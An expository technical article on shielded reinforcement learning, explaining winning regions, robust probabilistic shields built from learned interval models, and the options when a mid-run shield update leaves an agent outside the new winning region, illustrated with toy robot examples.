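# What a shielded agent should do when a shield update leaves it outside the new winning region

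## Shields, winning regions and learned models

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and sooner or later it will try something disastrous. To keep it safe, a component called a shield checks the current state and allows only actions that keep a stated safety property achievable. This requires a model of the environment, and designers seldom have an exact one, so they estimate the model from data and recompute the shield as the data accumulate. If a recomputed shield takes over in the middle of a task, the agent may be in a state that was proved safe under the old shield but not under the new one. What the agent should do then depends on what the old proof established, which takes a few definitions to explain.

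The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions and, for each pair of a state and an action, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends on the present state and action alone, not on the road by which the agent arrived. As a toy case, take a delivery robot that can go forward or back along a line of five positions:

| State | Forward leads to | Back leads to |
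|---|---|---|
| Dock | hall | dock |
| Hall | ramp | dock |
| Ramp | ledge | hall (probability 0.9) or ledge (0.1) |
| Ledge | pit | ramp (0.8) or pit (0.2) |
| Pit | pit | pit |

The robot earns a point each time it reaches the ramp, where the parcels are. The ramp and the ledge are slippery, so "back" sometimes moves the robot the wrong way, and if it falls into the pit, it cannot get out.

A safety property requires that something bad never happen, and any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. For the robot, the property is never to enter the pit. A violation occurs when the system reaches a state that the property forbids. Some properties depend on the past, for example that a valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. For these, designers add the relevant memory to the state, so that a violation again means reaching a forbidden state.

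*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields from work on reactive systems to reinforcement learning, placing the shield either before or after the agent's choice of action. A preemptive shield (or pre-shield) masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses. A post-posed shield (or post-shield) overrides the agent's choice with a safe action if the choice was unsafe. Masking suits learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names standard ones that do. Overriding works with any agent, even one that has stopped learning, but it obscures the link between action and reward because the environment responds to a different action from the one the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the agent for the unsafe proposal or assigning that proposal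 the reward the substitute earned. Under either scheme, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### The winning region

An action can be unsafe long before a violation occurs. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake well short of the edge. A shield must therefore keep the agent within the winning region, the set of states from which it can still be sure of avoiding a violation. When safety must be guaranteed, these are the states from which the agent can maintain the safety property whatever the environment does. This definition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

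One computes the region by deletion. Let $W_0$ be the set of all permitted states, and in each round throw out the states that have no action sure to stay inside:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible successors in } W_k \,\}$$

For the robot, $W_0$ contains the dock, the hall, the ramp and the ledge. Round one removes the ledge, because forward leads into the pit and back may do so. The ramp stays, because both of its actions lead to places in $W_0$. Round two removes the ramp, because forward leads to the ledge, now removed, and back may slide there. Round three removes nothing, because the robot can return from the hall to the dock with certainty, and can stay at the dock with certainty. The winning region is the dock and the hall.

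*GenSys* (2021), a paper on a tool for this kind of computation, shows in its correctness proof that the states remaining after $k$ rounds are those from which the agent can stay within the permitted states for at least $k$ steps. From the ramp, it can do so for one step but not two. When a further round changes nothing, the set is a fixed point, and it is the greatest one because it contains every other set of permitted states within which the agent could remain forever. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar, 2010) describes the same procedure as repeatedly applying a one-step operator, which collects the states from which the controller can force the system into a given set. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes among its preliminaries the classical result that the most permissive winning strategy is unique, depends only on the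 current state, and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

The shield allows an action exactly when every possible successor lies in the winning region $W$, so in the hall the robot may go back but not forward.

Every winning state has at least one allowed action, since the next round of deletion would have removed a state without one. An agent that starts in $W$ and follows allowed actions also never leaves $W$ while the model is correct. This property, called invariance, follows by induction, because each allowed action leads only to states in $W$, where the agent again has an allowed action. The induction works because $W$ stays the same from one step to the next.

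Alshiekh and colleagues prove both facts for a richer setting. They model the problem as a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the other player picks the next action. Each game state pairs a state of the safety property with a state of a coarse finite model of the environment. Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, the outflow is between zero and one litre a second, and the valve must keep any setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to six litres may come in during the three seconds the valve must stay open, which would fill the tank from 94 litres. They also show that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking it would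 bring a real chance of violation no matter how carefully the agent behaved afterwards.

In their construction, if the environment ever does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won for the shield from then on. This is reasonable, since a shield cannot be expected to work in worlds that its designers ruled out, but it means that the guarantee lapses as soon as the model turns out to be wrong.

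### Accepting a small risk

The shield that guarantees safety keeps the robot out of the pit, but also away from every parcel. Where rare accidents are tolerable, designers instead set a threshold $p$ on the probability of violation. For each state, they compute the lowest probability of violation that any policy (any rule for choosing actions) can ensure. This is 0 for the dock and the hall and 1 for the pit. On the ramp and the ledge the best policy always goes back, so the ramp's value $r$ and the ledge's value $l$ satisfy $r = 0.1\,l$ and $l = 0.8\,r + 0.2$, which gives about 2.2% for the ramp and 21.7% for the ledge. With $p$ at 5%, the winning region consists of the dock, the hall and the ramp. The shield allows an action if the probability of violation is at most $p$, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The robot may now fetch a parcel from the ramp but may not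 go forward from there.

After this change, a state in the region still has an allowed action, because its safest action meets the threshold, but the region is no longer invariant. Even with a correct model and a working shield, the robot slides from the ramp to the ledge one time in ten, and on the ledge neither action comes close to meeting the 5% threshold. Designers therefore need a fallback for states outside the region even if they never update the model or the shield. The survey mentions a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or a switch to the safest action available. A shield that takes the second approach, allowing only the actions with the lowest or nearly lowest probability of violation when it cannot prove safety, is called a best-effort shield.

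Another weakness is that the threshold applies separately in each state and ignores risks already taken. A robot that makes thirty trips to the ramp, each permitted by the shield, has about a 48% chance of falling into the pit. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that the classical shield is safe and permits every safe policy when the threshold is zero, but that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can do both. To limit accumulated risk, some shields track a violation budget, which is the probability of violation still allowed from the current state onward.

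Many probabilistic shields also look only a fixed number of steps ahead, and this horizon can determine whether they work at all. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using an environment where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a risk of slipping at each step. With shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policies were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as with no shield. With a horizon of 100 or more, the rate was zero.

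### Learning the model

So far the slip probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2, have come from nowhere. In practice somebody estimates them by counting: out of $N$ attempts to go back from the ramp, how many ended on the ledge? The observed frequency is uncertain, and a shield that treats it as exact inherits the error. An interval model replaces each unknown probability with a range. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the range to be the estimate plus or minus the half-width that Hoeffding's inequality supplies,

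$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the range misses the true value. Four times as much data halves the range. To cover the whole model at once, they divide the total error probability among all the transitions. The resulting set of models, the confidence set, then contains the true MDP with at least the stated probability. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution, as Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, point out, so the guarantee fails if the environment drifts.

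Within a confidence set the cautious course is to plan for the worst member. The robust value of a state is the lowest probability of violation that any policy can ensure from it under the worst model in the set. It equals 1 in forbidden states and elsewhere satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that the intervals permit for action $a$ in state $s$. (Where several solutions exist, $V$ is the smallest.) The probabilistic winning region is the set of states whose robust value is at most $p$. If the true model lies in the confidence set, the true risk under the safest policy can only be lower.

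Suppose engineers try "back" in a simulator 200 times on the ramp and 200 times on the ledge, and observe slip frequencies of 0.1 and 0.2. With $\delta$ at 0.05 for each, the half-width is 0.096, the worst-case slip probabilities are about 0.196 and 0.296, and the robust value of the ramp is 6.7%. That is over the threshold, so the ramp stays off limits. With 800 trials each and the same frequencies, the value is 4.1% and the ramp joins the region, although the ramp itself has not changed.

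*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared robust shields with shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact. The latter often earned good rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, while the robust shields met it. The measured safety rates are rough, because each came from only 15 test episodes per run, averaged over three runs. The paper gives stronger support by proving that any policy that obeys the robust shield meets the threshold on the true MDP, provided the confidence set contains that MDP. The drawback of robust shields is that, with too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

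No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible rather than merely rare, and the region for certain safety depends on that distinction. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions exist and must learn only their probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also treat the case where the designer knows only a minimum probability for any transition that exists.

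The agent acts under the current shield and records what happens. A program then re-estimates the intervals from the enlarged counts, synthesises a new shield and replaces the old one. Brorholt and colleagues repeat this loop every 1,000 episodes by default, where an episode is one run of the task from the initial state. The first shield, built on no data, classifies almost every action as unsafe and relies mostly on its fallback. A shield this strict would also block the exploration that could correct it, so their agent takes a random, unshielded action at 5% of steps. This rules out a strict safety guarantee during training.

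Their algorithm replaces the shield only between episodes. Systems that have very long episodes or run continuously lack these breaks, and replacing a shield mid-episode is risky even with a perfect model. Heck and colleagues prove that updating a shield at every step can permit an unsafe policy even if every shield in the series is safe. For example, suppose a start state leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, each with one fatal action, and the probability of death must not exceed one half. A shield that permits the fatal action in only one of the rooms is safe. But if the shield is updated to permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent has entered, an agent that takes it dies every time.

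With a learned model, the winning region can also shrink. Suppose the robot has gone up the ramp under the shield from the 800 trials, and while it is there, a new estimate with more slips raises the ramp's robust value above 5%. The old shield allowed the robot to go back and had a proof for that action, but under the new shield no action on the ramp meets the threshold. Which shield should now govern the robot, and how much of the safety guarantee it had when it left the dock still holds?

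## How a shield update can leave the agent outside the new winning region

Call the old region $W_{\text{old}}$ and the new region $W_{\text{new}}$, and let $s$ be the state that the agent occupies when the new shield takes over. The agent is in difficulty if $s$ belongs to $W_{\text{old}}$ but not to $W_{\text{new}}$. For a shield with threshold $p$ this means

$$V_{\text{old}}(s) \le p < V_{\text{new}}(s),$$

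where $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ are the robust values under the old and new confidence sets. The delivery robot on the ramp fits this description, with a value of 4.1% before the update and more than 5% after it. If it had already slid from the ramp to the ledge, it would be outside both regions, and the update would have nothing to do with it.

A shield update can leave the agent outside the new winning region even if the old shield allowed every action it took. For certain safety, the old shield's allowed actions keep the agent inside the old region $W_{\text{old}}$, but this invariance does not carry over to the new shield. The agent's next action has to start from the new region $W_{\text{new}}$, which may not contain all of $W_{\text{old}}$. The new region may be much larger than the old one and still omit the agent's current state.

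New data can leave the agent outside the winning region only if the shield has a nonzero risk threshold or the model's list of possible transitions can change. Otherwise, the winning region does not depend on the transition probabilities, so new estimates of them cannot change it.

### More data, smaller region

More data can make the worst case worse. The upper end of an interval is the observed slip frequency plus the half-width, so it rises if the frequency rises by more than the half-width falls. In the earlier example, the ramp joined the region when the number of trials went from 200 to 800, but that example held the observed slip frequencies fixed.

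Suppose an action has an unknown probability of failure, and $\delta$ is 0.05. After 100 trials without a failure, the confidence interval has a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 200} \approx 0.136$, using the formula from Suilen and colleagues, so the upper bound on the failure probability is also 0.136. Engineers then run 50 more trials and see 10 failures. The observed frequency is now 10/150, or 0.067, the half-width is 0.111, and the upper bound is 0.178. A shield with a threshold of 0.15 would allow the action after 100 trials and block it after 150. If this is the safest action in the agent's current state, that state drops out of the winning region.

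The new interval, from 0 to 0.178, contains the whole of the old one, so comparing the two doesn't reveal a problem. But all ten failures fell among the last 50 trials. If the failure rate had been constant, the chance of that would be less than one in 100,000, so something about the environment or the experiment probably changed. Pooling the trials discards this evidence because it ignores their order.

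Chance can have the same effect on a smaller scale. With 5 failures in the first 100 trials and 7 in the next 50, the bound rises from 0.186 to 0.191, and a constant failure rate would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. In a model with thousands of state-action pairs, we should expect some bounds to rise this way at an update. Most of these rises are harmless because the robust value stays on the same side of the threshold.

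Some estimators widen their intervals by design. The linearly updating intervals of Suilen and colleagues start from a prior interval and a strength, which is roughly the number of samples the prior counts for. An interval can grow again when new data conflict with it, so the estimate can follow a changing environment. These intervals carry no statistical guarantee, but Brorholt and colleagues use them by default. In their experiments, Hoeffding intervals, which need more data, sometimes failed to become precise enough.

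As long as the confidence sets are valid, designers can prevent the winning region from shrinking by intersecting each new confidence set with the earlier ones. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) uses this method to ensure that controller settings in its safe set stay there.

### Lost proofs and contradicted models

By the old proof, the safest policy from $s$ has a risk of at most $p$ if the true model lies in the old confidence set. The update's effect on this proof depends on whether the old and new sets still overlap.

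If the two sets share any models, the agent has a lost proof. The new model no longer proves the state safe, but the true environment may be one of the shared models, and the old policy still meets the threshold in all of those. The example with 10 failures in 150 trials is a lost proof judging by its intervals, although the order of the failures suggests something worse.

If the sets have no model in common, the old model is contradicted, and at least one of the sets excludes the true model. If the old set does, the old proof started from a false premise. Its conclusion may still be true, since the real risk could be above the old worst case and below $p$, but the proof no longer gives any reason to believe it.

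A single transition can make the old and new models contradict each other. An interval model contains an MDP only if every transition probability lies in its interval, so if the old and new intervals for one transition are disjoint, no MDP in the old model is in the new one. That transition may be in a part of the environment that the agent would never visit on its way to safety. The proof for $s$ uses only the transitions that the old safest policy can reach from $s$. If the old and new intervals for those transitions still overlap, engineers can treat the case as a lost proof, even if the old model was badly wrong elsewhere.

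A contradiction has several possible causes. Confidence sets sometimes exclude the true value even when all their assumptions hold, and the samples may not have been independent. The environment may also have changed, in which case the Hoeffding guarantee no longer holds and the new interval may be as wrong as the old one.

The environment can change without producing a contradiction or even shrinking the winning region. Suppose an action has failed 100 times in 10,000 trials, and its failure rate then jumps from 1% to 20%. After 100 more trials with 20 failures, the pooled frequency is 1.2% and the upper bound is 2.5%. The new shield still allows the action, even though it now fails 20% of the time. An agent using this shield is worse off than one that ends up outside the region, because nothing triggers a response.

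When safety constraints drift over time, the usual remedy is to give old data less weight, which means the region must be able to shrink. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) presents a method for choosing decisions under such constraints. Unlike the methods it builds on, it lets the set of safe decisions shrink at an update. The set may become empty, either because no safe decision is left or because the bounds are too cautious to certify one, and the algorithm stops in either case. This is workable for an optimiser, which can stop between experiments, but a robot halfway up a ramp still has to choose an action.

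### A shield that changes during the run

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, replace the shield while the system is running. Their shield sits between a traffic-light controller and the lights at a junction, and it can override the controller's choice of which direction gets the next green. It balances a fixed penalty for each override against the difference in length between the longest queue on the north-south road and the longest on the east-west road.

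Each state of the model records how many cars wait on each road and the controller's latest order. After every observed transition, a program multiplies the earlier counts for that state and action by a factor $\lambda$ below one and adds one to the count for the observed outcome, so older observations count for less. Every $t$ time units, the program builds a new model from these counts, computes a new shield and deploys it immediately. In the simulations, $t$ was 500 one-second steps, after a set-up period of 1,000 steps.

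In one simulation, traffic on the east-to-west road rose to 65% of all arrivals after 500 steps. The controller, which gave each direction a fixed 20 seconds, could not handle this, and the shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude. They also cut it by orders of magnitude in a simulated part of Helsinki with a section of highway blocked and shields at six junctions. With queues capped at nine cars, recomputing a shield took 0.158 seconds, compared with 632 seconds for an earlier method that treated the controller as an adversary.

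This is good evidence that a shield can be replaced mid-run and keep working, but it has little bearing on safety proofs. The shield minimises a long-run average cost, so it has no winning region for the junction to leave, and every state has a lowest-cost action. A bad replacement increases waiting time. The estimates would not support a safety proof either, because with $\lambda$ at 0.3, as in these experiments, the total weight of all past observations of a state and action settles at about 1.4 observations, far too few for a useful confidence interval.

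Pranger and colleagues' suggestion for avoiding needless recomputation does apply here. They propose running a statistical test for change, such as one that tracks the average queue in each lane, and recomputing only when the test detects a change. A test that accounts for the order of the observations would also have detected the ten late failures that the pooled interval did not show.

### States and actions missing from the new model

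So far both models have had the same states. If the program also learns the states, $s$ may have no counterpart in the new model, in which case $s$ has no robust value there.

Pranger and colleagues avoid this by setting a cut-off for each road, initially three cars, and treating every longer queue as if it were at the cut-off. This keeps the model finite, although queues can in principle grow without limit. When the agent observes a longer queue, the next update raises the cut-off to match, and later updates never lower it. Every real state therefore has a counterpart in every model, though sometimes a crude one.

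In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), the program starts with no knowledge of the environment's structure. It records what the agent observes and does, arranges these records in a tree, and merges branches whose futures are statistically similar. The merged branches become the states of the learned MDP. The program rebuilds this model from all the collected data at each update, so the new model may have a different number of states, and a state of the old model has no fixed counterpart in it. The method avoids this problem by updating only after a batch of episodes (1,000 in the experiments) and starting every episode in the initial state of both the environment and the model. Within an episode, the program may still be unable to match the agent to a state of the model. It follows the agent by moving the model to the successor whose label matches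 the latest observation, but no such successor exists if that observation has never followed that state and action in the data.

The learned model also has gaps where the agent has never tried an action in some state. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves safety unchanged and model it as leading back to the same state, which keeps the shield from blocking all exploration. For the final shield, which stays on after training, they model an untried action as leading to an extra state that violates the safety property.

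Switching between these conventions can move a state out of the winning region without any new observation. Suppose every tried action in a state is dangerous and one action is untried. The state looks safe under the training convention but not under the final one. An agent in that state when the final shield takes over would lose its proof of safety, which had rested on an assumption about the untried action rather than on data.

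The final convention has the odd consequence that the shield allows every action in a state where the agent has tried none. The shield blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is below 95% of the highest probability among the available actions. When every action leads to the violating state, that highest probability is zero, so no action can fall below the threshold.

In tests on 24 slippery grid maps of three designs, the learned shields helped on the larger maps of two designs. On one of the larger zigzag maps, where the direct route ran beside pits, unshielded agents needed about twice as many episodes as shielded ones to start reaching the goal. On the third design, where the pits lay farther from the best paths, the shields made hardly any difference. The first shield allows everything, so the agent has to commit some violations before the model contains any information about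 them. On the largest zigzag map, violations were still accumulating in some shielded runs at the end of training.

### States from which violation is already unavoidable

In the cases above, the agent may still be able to avoid a violation, but in others it cannot. Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state, in *Inevitable collision states*, as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for how the robot and the obstacles move, so a robot can be in such a state well before any contact. In the section *The region of inevitable collision* of his planning textbook, LaValle gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away, and adds that the region grows dramatically with speed.

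A model update can reveal that the agent is outside the winning region. Suppose a car is driving at 100 km/h towards a wall 60 metres away, with no room to steer around it. Under the old model, the brakes can slow the car at up to 8 m/s², so it needs about 48 metres to stop and is in the winning region. New data on a wet road lower the figure to 5 m/s², which raises the stopping distance to about 77 metres. If the new model is right, the car will hit the wall at about 47 km/h even under full braking, and no shield can prevent it.

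Discovering that every policy from a state ends in a violation means that the old model was wrong or the environment has changed. If the old confidence set had contained the true model, some policy from that state would have kept the risk at or below $p$. So if a proof is lost while the old set is still right, a violation is not inevitable.

A large robust value, on the other hand, does not prove that violation is unavoidable, because it describes the worst model in the set. To find out whether the new model really condemns the state, replace the worst model with the most favourable one:

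$$U(s) = \min_{a}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,U(s').$$

As before, $U$ equals 1 in forbidden states and is the smallest solution where several exist. If $U(s)$ is at most $p$, the state may still meet the threshold, but the data are insufficient to prove it. If $U(s)$ exceeds $p$, no policy can meet the threshold under any model in the new set, and if $U(s)$ equals 1, violation is certain under all of these models.

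Fraichard and Asama compute motions that keep a robot out of inevitable collision states whatever unexpected obstacles it meets. An equivalent shield would keep the agent away from states that a plausible future update could place outside the winning region, but this would leave the agent an even smaller region to operate in.

### Recomputation that only takes in what happened

Recomputing a shield can change it even when the model stays the same. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute shields while the agent is running, because covering every state in advance soon becomes infeasible. An earlier project took about six hours to compute a comparable shield in advance, looking ten steps ahead.

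Their agent shares corridors with other moving agents, called adversaries, and makes choices only at corners and crossings. The designers have a probabilistic model of how each adversary chooses its route. While the agent travels along one corridor, a program builds a small MDP of the immediate future and computes, for each corridor the agent could take next, the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a fixed horizon. If an adversary chooses a direction in the meantime and enough time remains, the program recomputes these probabilities from the observed situation.

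The transition probabilities stay the same, and the recomputation only replaces a random event with its outcome. Before the adversary moved, the value of a corridor $c$ was an average over the adversary's possible moves $m$:

$$\mathrm{val}(c) = \sum_{m} \Pr(m)\,\mathrm{val}(c \mid m).$$

An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero. A corridor with zero risk therefore keeps zero risk whatever the adversary does, as Könighofer and colleagues note.

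A corridor with a small positive risk has no such protection. Suppose the adversary turns towards it with probability 0.2, and the risk of collision is 20% if it does and zero otherwise. The risk before the adversary moves is 4%, which meets a 5% threshold, but it rises to 20% if the adversary turns towards the corridor. The model was still correct, because the 4% already included the chance of that turn. As with the delivery robot that slides from the ramp to the ledge under an unchanged shield, the agent has not lost a proof through an update.

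In this design the shield compares each corridor with the safest one available, and allows corridor $c$ if $\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(c)$ is no greater than the lowest value among the options. Here $\delta$ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1, no longer an error probability. At least one corridor always passes. If any corridor has zero risk and $\delta$ is above 0, only zero-risk corridors pass. An adversary's move before the next crossing cannot make any of them risky.

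The zero covers only the horizon. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an extended version, warn that the agent may reach a state where every available action is risky, and recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between neighbouring decision points. They also acknowledge that the agent may arrive at a crossing before the computation finishes, so the method suits only settings where the agent can wait. In the original experiments, on a two-player version of the computer game Snake with a horizon of 15, the shielded agent never lost through a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of games, compared with 54% for the unshielded agent.

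Brorholt and colleagues update the shield only between episodes, which avoids switching shields in the middle of a task, but the initial state may still fall outside the new winning region.

### The ledge example

The responses to the problem are easiest to compare on a single case, with invented numbers. A walking robot is on a narrow mountain ledge when the shield changes. This is a different robot from the delivery robot, and a different ledge. The safety property forbids falling, the threshold $p$ is 0.05, and the robot cannot stay where it is, because anything left on the ledge falls sooner or later. Three manoeuvres lead to ground that is safe in both models:

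| Manoeuvre | Steps | Worst-case fall probability, old model | Worst-case fall probability, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Across | 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Detour | 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Each probability covers the whole manoeuvre and is the highest that the confidence set permits. Since the robot faces no further risk once it reaches safe ground, the ledge's robust value under each model is the smallest number in that model's column. Under the old model it is 0.02, for going back, and the old shield allows both "back" and "detour". Under the new model it is 0.06, for taking the detour, so no manoeuvre meets the threshold any more and the ledge drops out of the winning region. Going back, which had the lowest worst-case risk under the old model, now has the highest.

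To tell whether the robot has a lost proof or a contradicted model, one needs the lower ends of the intervals as well as the worst cases. The old interval for the probability of falling on the way back is [0.00, 0.02]. The new interval comes in two variants, both wider than the old one, as can happen when engineers re-estimate from recent data alone. In both variants, the old and new intervals for "across" and "detour" overlap.

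In variant A the new interval for "back" is [0.01, 0.08]. It overlaps the old interval from 0.01 to 0.02, so this is a lost proof. If the true probability lies in that overlap, the old safety bound for going back still holds. Intersecting the two intervals would leave the worst case at 0.02 and keep the ledge in the winning region.

In variant B, the new interval is [0.03, 0.08]. Its intersection with the old interval is empty, which makes this a contradicted model. If the new interval is right, the robot falls at least 3% of the time on the way back, more often than in the old model's worst case. Even so, a fall from the ledge is not inevitable. The true probability could be 3%, comfortably within the threshold, or 8%, and the robot cannot determine which from either model.

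## Keeping the previous shield until the agent is safe or the episode ends

One response is to delay the switch for any agent that it would leave outside the new winning region. The old shield stays in force until the agent enters that region or the episode ends. The walking robot would go back along the ledge, as it would have done without the update.

The argument for this response has four premises:

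1. The old shield is sound, meaning that its proof holds for every model in the old confidence set.
2. The true model is in that set.
3. The agent obeyed the old shield, so its state is in the old region.
4. The environment has not changed since the engineers collected the old data.

If all four are true, the old guarantee still holds. If that guarantee uses a threshold $p$, the old model's safest policy leads to a violation with probability at most $p$ from the current state onward. If it guarantees safety with certainty, nothing the old shield allows will ever lead to a violation.

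This argument does not use the new model. The old proof is a theorem about a set of models, so data cannot make it false. A value of $V_{\text{new}}(s)$ above $p$ describes only the worst model in the new set. The new data matter only as evidence about whether the true model was ever in the old set and whether the environment has changed since the engineers measured it.

### Whether the old proof covers the current state

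A robust shield is sound by construction because it assumes the worst model in the set. Brorholt and colleagues also test optimistic shields, which assume the most favourable model. In their example, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. A robust shield blocks this action and an optimistic one allows it. An agent that falls back on an optimistic shield, or on one computed from a single estimated model, has no guarantee to preserve, even if the true model is in the old set. Any guarantee also ends at the shield's horizon, so an agent whose shield looks 100 steps ahead has to reach safety within those 100 steps.

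The premise about obedience is the easiest to check, because the check does not require reconstructing what the agent did. If $V_{\text{old}}(s)$ is at most $p$, the state is in the old region, and the risk from there on does not depend on how the agent reached it. Obedience alone does not show that the state is in the old region, since the delivery robot can slide off the ramp while obeying its shield. Many agents also do not always obey the shield during training. With the 5% rate of unshielded random actions that Brorholt and colleagues use, a 100-step episode has only a 0.6% chance of containing none.

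If the old value is also above $p$, falling back only replaces one best-effort shield with another, because the agent has no old proof to return to. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, where an aircraft has to keep its vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random, the shield relied mostly on its best-effort rule.

The argument for keeping the old shield fails most dangerously when the environment has changed, because the old shield is then the outdated one. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with shields built on explicit assumptions about what the environment can do. A monitor checks these assumptions at every time step. Once the environment violates one, the formal guarantees may lapse and the old shield could lead to imminent failure, so the method repairs the specification and computes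 a new shield. Detection is simple in that setting because a single event that the assumptions exclude refutes them. A learned probability interval is harder to refute. One fall on the way back along the ledge is compatible with a fall probability of 0.02, so engineers have to judge from statistics whether the environment has changed, often using the same data that triggered the update.

### Two confidence sets at once

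The remaining premise, that the true model is in the old set, is the weakest of the four. The old shield's designers could rely on it as far as they trusted their confidence level. The update brings new evidence, which may count against the old evidence.

In variant A of the ledge example, the old interval for falling on the way back is [0.00, 0.02] and the new one is [0.01, 0.08]. Suppose each interval contains the true probability with confidence 0.95. Then both contain it with probability at least 0.90, even if they share data, because the two chances of error add up to at most 0.10. If both do, the true probability lies in their intersection, [0.01, 0.02], and going back meets the threshold comfortably.

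The joint confidence level is 0.90, although the old interval alone gives the same upper bound with 0.95, because the designer chooses the bound after seeing both intervals. A designer who would have used the old interval whatever the new data showed is wrong at most 5% of the time, but one who keeps the lower of the two upper ends could be wrong because of an error in either interval. Computing each interval at 0.975 restores the joint level to 0.95, and with Hoeffding's inequality this makes the intervals only about 9% wider.

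Learned shields do not usually make this correction. Brorholt and colleagues' Hoeffding-based estimator divides a total error probability of 0.1 among the transitions of one model, leaving none for the next. Two successive models then both hold with probability at least 0.80, and each further update lowers this bound. Their default estimator produces intervals with no guarantee, so falling back on the previous shield has to be justified by engineering judgement.

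There is a good objection to falling back even in variant A. A confidence level describes how often a procedure succeeds across possible data sets, not how probable it is that the old interval is right given everything known now. The new interval is 0.07 wide and overlaps the old one by only 0.01. Someone who knew only the new interval, and considered every value in it equally likely, would put the chance that the true probability is at most 0.02 at one in seven. That figure is too low because it ignores the old data, which favour low values. Still, a narrow overlap is weak support for the old bound, and engineers who have both data sets should weigh them together instead of just checking whether the intervals touch.

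In variant B the new interval is [0.03, 0.08], which does not overlap the old one, so at least one of them is wrong. If all the statistical assumptions hold, the chance of at least one being wrong is at most 10%. The strongest claim the two intervals still support is that the true probability lies in one or the other. That is false only if both are wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This puts the risk of going back at no more than 0.08, so a robot that keeps the old shield may run a risk of 0.08, although the shield's designers meant to allow no more than the threshold of 0.05.

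### What to compute before falling back

Engineers can work out in advance what the old shield would risk if the new model were right. Let $\pi$ be the safest policy under the old model. Its worst-case probability of violation under the new model satisfies

$$E(s) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{\text{new}}(s,\pi(s))}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,E(s').$$

This is the equation for the robust value without the minimum over actions, since the policy has already chosen the action. The other useful number is the risk of the worst policy that the old shield allows. If $A_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the set of actions that the old shield allows in state $s$, it satisfies

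$$F(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{old}}(s)}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{\text{new}}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,F(s').$$

As before, both equal 1 in forbidden states and are the smallest solutions. Heck and colleagues use a calculation like the second to decide whether a shield is safe. They prove that a shield of the kind they construct is safe if and only if the worst policy it allows meets the threshold from the initial state. They assume one known model, and their shields use the agent's whole history. The maximum over $P$ adapts their calculation to a confidence set.

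On the ledge, $E$ is 0.08, the new worst case for going back. $F$ is also 0.08, because the old shield allows "back" and "detour", and the detour's worst case is only 0.06.

Neither number can certify the fallback, because the agent is in this position only when $V_{\text{new}}(s)$, the lowest value that any policy achieves, is above $p$, so $E$ and $F$ must be above $p$ too. The check measures how much the agent could lose or gain by going back. The worst case for going back is 0.02 higher than for the detour if the new model is right, and 0.02 lower if the old model is right. The possible loss equals the possible gain, so the decision depends on which model deserves more trust. Had the new model put the worst case for going back at 0.60, the possible loss would be much larger than the possible gain, and even a modest doubt about the old model should be enough to rule out the fallback.

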